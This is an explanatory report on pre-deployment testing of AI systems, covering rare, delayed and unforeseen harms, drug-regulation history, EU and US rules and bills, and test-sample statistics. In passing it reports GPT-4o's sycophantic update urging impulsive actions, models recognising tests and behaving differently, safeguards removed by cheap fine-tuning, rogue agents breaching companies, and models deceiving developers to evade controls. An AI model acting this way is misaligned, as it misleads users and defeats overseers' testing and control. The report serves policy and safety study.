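# Pre-deployment testing requirements for AI systems: detecting rare, delayed and unforeseen harms

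## What pre-deployment testing is and which harms it can miss

Pre-deployment testing is any testing of an AI system before its release to users, whether by the developer or by others. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, it mostly takes two forms. In an evaluation, testers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behavior, either by hand or with other models. Much early AI policy concentrates on the pre-deployment stage. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, calls such testing necessary but not sufficient.

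Pre-deployment testing can miss a rare failure that will occur often once a model is widely used. TechRound reported that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, a figure OpenAI confirmed. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million prompts would occur about 2,500 times a day, yet a developer who tested the model on 5,000 prompts would almost certainly not see it.

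### Rare, delayed and unforeseen harms

The failure in this example is a rare harm, meaning one that is very unlikely in any single use but can become likely across many uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a model that gives safe answers throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information to somebody over billions of requests. An ordinary test misses this because it has too few trials. How much this matters depends on how severe the harm is. A few thousand rude answers a day are a nuisance, while a single usable recipe for a chemical weapon could be a catastrophe.

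Running more trials does not help detect a delayed harm, which appears only after long or repeated use. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might, over several months, come to depend on it for comfort and see less of other people. Every answer might look kind and sensible. A tester who scores answers one at a time would then find nothing to object to, however many they scored, because each trial is too short. Early use is also a poor sample of later use. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a broader range of tasks, as time goes on. A study of users in their first week would therefore observe habits that many of them later outgrow.

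An unforeseen harm is a kind of harm that no test was designed to detect. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not made it an explicit part of hands-on testing, and had no deployment evaluation that tracked it.

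Calling this harm "unforeseen" is slightly too generous, because people at the company had thought of it but had no test aimed at it. A longer list of known dangers will not help in harder cases, where nobody has thought of the harm. One response is to test on realistic material and see what goes wrong. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that tests are most useful when they cover the situations a model will face, without requiring evaluators to anticipate every way it could fail.

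These categories overlap. Testing missed sycophancy because there was no test for it, but OpenAI's concerns also included emotional over-reliance, which takes time to develop. The distinction still matters because a developer who responds to every miss by adding more questions of the same type will reduce only the rare harms.

Testing can also miss failures that arise from what happens to a model afterwards. CFG points out that customers and developers build on a model after its release. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards by training it further on a few hostile examples, for as little as $200, and supporting software and tools can give a model abilities that it did not show alone. CFG also warns of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This may change how the model behaves, so even a large and well-aimed test could give a misleading result.

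### Where testing before sale came from

American drug law, which developed in response to disasters, is the best-known model for testing a product before sale. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, manufacturers did not have to send the government any information before selling a drug. The government had the burden of proving that a label was false (Meadows 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*).

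In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee set out to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, found them satisfactory, and that the company then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

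A few simple animal experiments would have exposed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol was toxic. The firm's owner still claimed that nobody there could have foreseen the result. The firm had broken no rule on safety testing, because none existed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only for misbranding, because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not.

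Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which for the first time required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before marketing it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how the act changed the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs to one that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones. The agency's power was still limited, because applications were approved automatically if it did not act on them within a certain period.

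Thalidomide prompted the next change. The German firm Chemie Grünenthal had marketed it as a sleeping pill, but it damaged the unborn children of women who took it, a harm that examining the women themselves would not reveal. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of birth defects worldwide at more than ten thousand. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept the drug off the American market, and the publicity helped a stronger law pass Congress. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required firms to supply substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as proof that it was safe. Firms also needed the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas previously they could sell it if the agency did not object.

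*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the sequence that grew up around these rules. A firm tests a new molecule on animals first. Phase I trials then check for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease, and Phases II and III examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The firm submits the results in a very large dossier, on which the regulator bases its decision. After approval, the regulator often orders further trials, known as Phase IV. It also collects reports of adverse events, inspects factories, and can change a drug's label or take it off the market. Collecting and analysing harms after release is called post-market surveillance. Meadows explains that it is needed because clinical trials cannot predict all of a drug's effects.

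That concession is notable because AI policy so often takes drug regulation as its model, and drugs are in one respect the easier case. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulators usually know where to look for harm. Many medicines place heavy demands on the liver, so researchers have developed good measures of liver damage and good statistics on how often it occurs. For the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, they see deep uncertainty about what the harms are, so a regulator could copy the entire system of drug trials and still not know what to measure.

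### Four ways to attach rules to a test

The loosest alternative to FDA-style approval is voluntary testing, in which the developer decides whether to test and which outside testers get access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models on this voluntary basis. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff can measure what the underlying model can do.

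Under compulsory disclosure, a developer must report its tests or their results but does not need permission to go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell's example is a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that required developers of certain powerful models to send test results to the government. The value of such a rule depends on what readers can do with the report. If a developer did not test for a harm, it will have nothing to disclose about that harm.

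Assessment against a standard goes further, because the product must meet stated requirements before it goes on sale. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach to high-risk uses of AI. Developers know the requirements in advance, which is an advantage over case-by-case judgement. But a standard can only contain what its drafters thought to include, so it offers little protection against unforeseen harms.

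In an approval regime, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as releasing it. The regulator will probably demand stronger evidence than the firm would have demanded of itself, so the firm tests more. The firm also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust, because it will need approval for later products. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the official decision. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for approval regulation of frontier AI to be seriously considered. The US government has so far declined to adopt it. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up voluntary testing and states that its provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing.

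The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the American testing scheme has become de facto licensing. By its account, the White House invoked export controls after Anthropic widened access to two of its models, and Anthropic shut the models down until the controls were lifted after private negotiations. Cato opposes licensing in any form. It predicts that the government will punish companies that refuse tests, but one episode is too little evidence for that. Its complaint about secrecy is better supported, since as of September 2026 the White House had not published the testing framework it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Cato concedes that a formal approval regime would at least have to publish its reasons and hear appeals.

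### The two errors in a release decision

A decision-maker can err by releasing a harmful system or by holding back a safe one. "Safe" here means that the benefits outweigh the harm, since no useful drug or model is entirely harmless. Elixir sulfanilamide is a pure example of the first error. The second error also does damage, but its victims are harder to identify because a patient who dies waiting for a treatment may never learn that it existed.

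This second kind of damage did eventually gain advocates in drug regulation. Meadows reports that people long praised the quality of the FDA's reviews while criticising their slowness. From 1987 the agency let patients with life-threatening diseases and no alternative take promising drugs that were still under study. In 1992 it formalised accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug based on an encouraging sign, such as a shrinking tumour, and requires the manufacturer to confirm the actual benefit later. A law passed the same year charged companies fees that paid for a 60 per cent increase in review staff. With AI, the damage from holding back includes the work that businesses cannot do when a model disappears, which Cato stresses, and the software flaws that defenders do not find in time.

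For the same evidence, a stricter approval threshold blocks more harmful systems but also more safe ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it delays the release of safe systems. The effect of a testing requirement also depends on what happens when the regulator doesn't decide in time. Under the 1938 act, an overworked FDA risked releasing harmful drugs because applications it failed to reach were approved by default. After 1962, drugs needed explicit approval, so the same backlog kept good drugs from patients.

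### What counts as deployment

All of this assumes that deployment begins at a clear moment, but drug regulators learned early that this moment can be hard to identify. The United States had not approved thalidomide for sale by 1962, yet the Embryo Project Encyclopedia reports that about 20,000 American patients had by then taken it as part of an unregulated clinical trial.

The nearest equivalent in AI is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this from development because the system is already doing useful work, though only for its maker. It often has fewer protections than the public version will have. Companies run "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and an internal system may be able to change experimental code or start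 training other models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. A test that a company completes the day before public release may therefore come months after the model began its riskiest work.

Legal definitions of deployment differ on whether internal use counts. Kwon and Casper find that the California and New York laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Both laws add separate duties for models in extensive internal use, but neither defines "extensive". The EU's AI Act uses the term "putting into service", which includes a supplier's own use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* concludes that in most cases one could read "deploy" to cover more than public or commercial release.

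Even under a broader definition, it can be unclear when to test. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that its developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may be substantially different, though each change looked too small to require a new assessment. Staff may also move gradually from trying a model out to depending on it, with no clear deployment date.

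In a staged release, the developer first gives the system to a small or selected group and widens access as evidence of safety accumulates, much as drug trials move from a few volunteers to many patients. The American order of June 2026 envisages something similar, with the government having access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners". Problems that those partners find are evidence gathered after deployment to them but before deployment to the general public.

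AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, can also cause harm while they are being tested. A chatbot under test produces text for an evaluator to read, but an agent with a live internet connection can send messages, change files or break into someone else's computer. Agents have already done this kind of damage. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that rogue agents had breached companies only weeks before the White House completed its framework. Testers therefore have to contain the test itself, because the harm can reach outsiders before anyone has decided whether to release the model.

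## What laws, orders and bills require before release

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires companies to get a regulator's permission before releasing a general-purpose model. Both rely on duties to test, publish and report, and the United States also relies on voluntary promises. Several bills in the US Congress would go further, and the two strongest date from December 2026. The legal definitions in these rules matter for rare, delayed and unforeseen harms because they can exclude a harm before anyone has designed a test for it.

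### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, scoring credit, marking exams and serving as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Article 9 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to identify and reduce its known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The supplier must also test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has set in advance. It must then complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The supplier does this check itself for most of the listed uses, but outside bodies do it for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety laws already require an outside check.

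These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Amendments made that year in the Digital Omnibus package delayed them until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

A probabilistic threshold is sensible for rare harms because the supplier must state how often a failure may happen. But the Act lets the supplier choose the number and does not specify how many trials must support it. The pre-sale test excludes unforeseen harms because it is limited to "foreseeable" ones, although Article 9 also requires the supplier to reconsider its risks using data gathered after sale.

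The most useful provision for detecting delayed harms is Article 60, which is optional. It lets suppliers of systems for the listed uses test them in real-world conditions before sale for up to six months, with a possible six-month extension, which is long enough to see some habits form. If the national authority does not answer an application within 30 days, the test can generally go ahead, a default similar to the one in the 1938 drug act.

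The duties for general-purpose models already apply. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses.

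A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release it, but they do not have to wait for its decision. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviors, and is the only regime discussed here that explicitly provides for testing beyond listed risks. Manipulation could include harms that build up over months of conversation, though the Code does not prescribe trials of that length.

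### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or at the release of each new model, but the law doesn't require anyone to approve it before release. After release, all covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. Those above the revenue threshold must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

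New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban. Illinois also has a law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, groups it with the other two as closely related.

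California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition covers a rare harm if it is large enough, but not an unforeseen one, at least until it has happened once and become foreseeable. The "single incident" requirement also excludes most delayed harms. If a chatbot slowly worsened the depression of a million lonely people, the harm would not come from a single incident, no matter how many of them were seriously harmed.

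The framework duty is more flexible than the definition suggests, because a developer that promised longer or broader tests would have to carry them out, but developers have little legal reason to make such promises. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. The main federal bill of summer 2026 already uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as the California law.

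### The federal system, on paper and in practice

The federal government's formal arrangements are all voluntary. Agreements in May 2026 brought Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI into CAISI's testing, which concentrates on national security. The executive order of June 2 then set up a review period. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, describe the order as a call for developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. A harm that takes three months to develop would not appear in that time. If CAISI has not finished within 30 days, nothing in the order stops the developer from releasing the model.

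On September 29, the White House reached a separate accord with six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the dates came on December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

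These are promises about how a company organises itself, and none of the deadlines depends on the release of a model. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who stayed for years might well notice a slow harm that a 30-day review would miss. But a company could meet every deadline and still release a model that its auditor had not yet examined.

In practice the government has more power than its documents suggest, as its use of export controls against two Anthropic models showed. The system seems to combine voluntary testing with an occasional government veto. The testing framework was still unpublished in September, so developers could not know in advance what would trigger a veto, and outsiders could not easily judge whether the tests covered anything beyond the national-security dangers CAISI was set up to measure.

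### Bills that would make testing compulsory

The oldest of the four main proposals is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers who use more than a set amount of computation in training to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the testing program. Developers who didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, which lists no action on the bill since its referral to a Senate committee on September 29, 2025.

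Under this bill, developers would have to take part in the tests, but there is no pass mark. The program's stated purpose is to give Congress empirical data for later rules (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Within 360 days, the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Under the U.S. Senate text, the plan would analyse what the tests revealed about weapons potential, self-replication, scheming and the automation of AI development, and recommend standards, certification and licensing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for taking superintelligence seriously, and points out that the department could consider even nationalisation. The bill focuses on dangers that people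 have already identified, most of them dramatic, and is better suited to finding out how likely these are than to finding others.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a much milder discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that it would have given CAISI a statutory basis. The draft's preemption language could also have overridden the three state frontier laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the override would have lasted three years and that the draft's federal testing program was voluntary.

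#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Scott Franklin, also a Republican, next proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Trahan among the original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on larger developers. All covered developers would have to publish a report on a new model's risk assessments before or at release. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses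 to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The principle is reasonable, but it depends heavily on estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and could cause a disaster costing $100 billion. The model passes easily if the yearly chance of disaster is one in a thousand, because the expected loss is $100 million, but it fails if the chance is one in ten, because the expected loss is then $10 billion. Testing must be able to distinguish these two cases to show whether the developer complies.

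An IVO would report at least every six months, regardless of when models are released, so a developer could release a model between reports. Developers would not have to retain an IVO until at least a year after the department had licensed one with room for a client, so slow licensing would delay the checks without delaying releases. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

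The rules on losing a licence may do more than the reports to uncover unforeseen harms. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. The department would also revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete. An IVO would therefore have reason to look for new problems, and perhaps also to list every weakness it could imagine to protect itself.

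But the bill adopts the terms "foreseeable" risk and "single incident" from California's definition of catastrophic risk. The emergency powers depend on the same definition, so no slow harm could trigger them. The bill has a similar gap for updates. A developer must publish a new report after a "substantial modification", which means a significant change in how it deploys the model, such as a new feature or the release of its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model more sycophantic but left its deployment much as it was, so it arguably would not have counted. Sycophancy is also not a catastrophic risk under the bill.

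After release, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Such reports could reveal a failure that went unseen before release because the model could tell it was being tested.

The July version would also have overridden state laws on the same subjects, and would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The White House could no longer have used export controls as it did with Anthropic, at least on those grounds. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version does not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards, and that Obernolte has not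 formally joined it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it would arguably make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now.

#### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

The SAFE AI Act would give the government a role inside AI companies. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a draft text on December 2. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger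 rules.

Hashim and colleagues describe a draft under which government evaluators inside the companies would test models before either internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal deployment would keep companies from relying on a model for months before it is tested.

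Two other parts of the draft could address harms that nobody has predicted. The first would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Developers would be liable even if no regulator had listed the harm in advance, so they would have a reason to look for it. This would probably not help a user who slowly became dependent on a chatbot, since a user is not a third party. The second would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which would leave more time for one model's delayed effects to appear before its successor replaced it. The drawback is that although the emergency powers would begin almost at once, most of the rest would take effect only after 18 months.

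Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of these bills that would create a true approval regime. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of it on December 3. According to Hashim and colleagues, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the checking. The developer could not release the model until the review was finished. Hashim and colleagues add that the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, but this is only partly right. The administration has shown that it can keep a model off the market, but only by improvising, whereas a statutory licence would apply to every advanced model, whether or not it had alarmed the White House.

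The table compares the regimes on the same points. California's terms stand for the state laws, and the July text for the FRONTIER Act.

| Regime and coverage | Who tests | Due before release | Length of review, and what happens if it is unfinished | Who can stop a release | Owed after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Mostly the supplier | Risk management, tests, conformity assessment | No fixed length; no sale until the assessment is complete | An outside assessor in some cases; national authorities once on sale | Monitoring, reports of serious incidents |
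| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer, with outside evaluators in many cases under the Code | Evaluations; under the Code, a risk report | No waiting period; release goes ahead | European Commission, by restriction or recall | Reports of serious incidents |
| California, models above 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Published risk summary and framework | No review | Nobody; the state can seek penalties | Incident reports within 15 days |
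| CAISI agreements and June 2026 order, models that developers volunteer | CAISI | Access to the model | Up to 30 days under the order; release can go ahead | Nobody under the order; export controls in practice | No binding duty |
| September 2026 accord, six companies | Internal team and hired auditor | Nothing tied to a release | No date for completing an audit | Nobody | Review by a board committee |
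| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, models above a computation threshold | Department of Energy | Participation in federal tests | No pass mark | The department can penalise those who refuse to take part | Findings feed a plan for permanent rules |
| FRONTIER Act, models above 10²⁶ operations | Developer; IVO for the very large | Published risk report | IVO reports at least every six months; release goes ahead | Commerce Secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audit |
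| SAFE AI Act draft, frontier models | Government evaluators | Compliance with federal safety standards | Most duties start after 18 months | Commerce Secretary | Incident reports, liability |
| MONITOR Act, advanced models | IVOs | Approval | The model waits | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Any stronger state duties |

### Whether drug-style approval suits frontier AI

*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023 and how policy then moved towards published safety frameworks, the approach that California took. The MONITOR Act revives licensing, so the objections that Carpenter and Ezell raised in 2024 are relevant again. They accept that approval can work well for drugs, but find that frontier AI is a poor fit for it in four respects.

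An AI system is hard to define as a product for approval. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may retrain a model every few weeks, and customers add their own instructions and tools. Supporters of approval reply that regulators already handle products that change. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, takes the FDA's oversight of high-risk medical devices, including software, as its model and recommends checks throughout a system's life instead of a single examination. That answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to decide which changes need a new review. Reviewing every update would delay harmless fixes, while reviewing only new features would let through an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

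Carpenter and Ezell's second difficulty is deep uncertainty about what the harms are. The Ada Lovelace Institute would put the burden of proof on developers. At present, a developer may release a model when nobody knows whether it is dangerous, whereas under an approval regime that uncertainty would be a reason to wait. This is probably the best argument for approval, because it does not require regulators to predict anything, but it works only if some evidence would satisfy them. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says that testers can learn a great deal about a model but cannot yet tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. *Certified Safe*, which favours approval, says the main obstacles include specifying what a model must show before deployment and the lack of reliable experiments. Without an agreed standard of proof, an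 approval body might refuse models arbitrarily, or approve any that passed whatever tests existed.

The risks can also spread. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a model that helps with a cyberattack can harm people who have never used it, and nobody can recall weights that a thief has copied. This objection also seems to be a reason to want more evidence before release. Drug regulators can tolerate fairly small trials partly because they can withdraw a drug when reports of harm come in, and withdrawing a model can be less effective. The better conclusion may be that a gate at public release comes too late. *Certified Safe* proposes two gates, one before a large training run and one before deployment, and the SAFE draft's tests before internal use follow a similar logic.

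Finally, a single company usually sponsors a drug through its trials and answers for the results, but with AI, one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public as a companion. This division matters less for catastrophic risks, because the capabilities in question come from a handful of developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. The division matters a lot for delayed harms, because whether people come to depend on a companion app may have as much to do with its reminders, memory and price plan as with the underlying model. A regulator that examined only the model would miss those features.

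Supporters of compulsory testing disagree about who should do it. The Washington Examiner article argues for licensed private verifiers, because the tests still have to be invented and a market would draw money and talent into the work. It names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small organisations that now depend on whatever access they can negotiate. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent, though the strength of any pre-release requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity. It also thinks that liability for severe harms would give the other duties consequences, and that the hardest part is turning this principle into a workable standard. For unforeseen harms, liability has an advantage over both private and government testing, because a court can consider the harm that actually occurred. However,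 it can do so only afterwards, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

Even a regime that overcame all four objections would still need surveillance after release, as drug approval does. It could catch some of the less rare and less delayed harms by requiring more or longer trials than a developer would choose, but withholding approval would not reveal unknown harms.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system, but suggest that governments first learn from lighter forms of regulation and better methods of testing. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has roughly this design, with compulsory tests first and a proposal for permanent rules within 360 days. If the Energy Department spent a year testing for weapons and scheming, Congress could learn how to license models against those dangers, but it would get very little evidence about what happens to people who use a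 chatbot every day.

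## Statistical theory: how many tests it takes to rule out a rare harm

The EU's AI Act does not specify how many trials to run, but testers can calculate the number with elementary statistics, at least for a harm they would recognise if it happened. For a product that millions of people use every day, the number can be in the billions.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction p of conversations and that a tester samples n conversations at random. Each has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester finds no failures, p could still be above zero, and the question is how far above. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the solution of

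(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. For example, a surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a complication cannot rule out a risk as high as 3%.

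A developer who tests a chatbot on 10,000 conversations and finds no failures can bound the failure rate at 3 in 10,000. If the chatbot then handles a billion conversations a day, that bound allows up to 300,000 failures a day. To limit the expected number to one a day, the developer must show that the failure rate is at most one in a billion, which takes about 3 billion clean tests. Even this limit would be too weak for the worst harms. If society could tolerate at most one usable recipe for a chemical weapon per decade, the developer would need about 11 trillion clean tests.

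These figures are upper limits, and the true failure rate may be far lower, or zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on how plausible its safety was before the test.

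The rule requires far fewer tests for common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and notes that AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520. The paper fairly argues that current discussion neglects what such benchmarks can establish. But the number of prompts needed rises in inverse proportion to the harm rate, and 520 clean responses cannot rule out a rate of 0.5%.

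Requiring zero failures would also block many models that meet the standard. If the limit is one failure in a billion conversations, a model that fails once in two billion has half the allowed failure rate, but it would have only a 22% chance of completing 3 billion tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, its true failure rate would need to be about a sixtieth of the limit. The developer could instead allow one failure, but the bound would then rise to about 4.7/n, so the test would need 4.7 billion conversations. Only more tests can reduce both the chance of passing a model that exceeds the limit and the chance of blocking one that meets it.

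### The mileage problem for self-driving cars

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock on self-driving cars. Its baseline is the 2013 record of human drivers, when crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

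That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars kill people at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the developer would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. For a 5% improvement, the developer would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are common enough that 3.9 million miles without one, or two months of driving, would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

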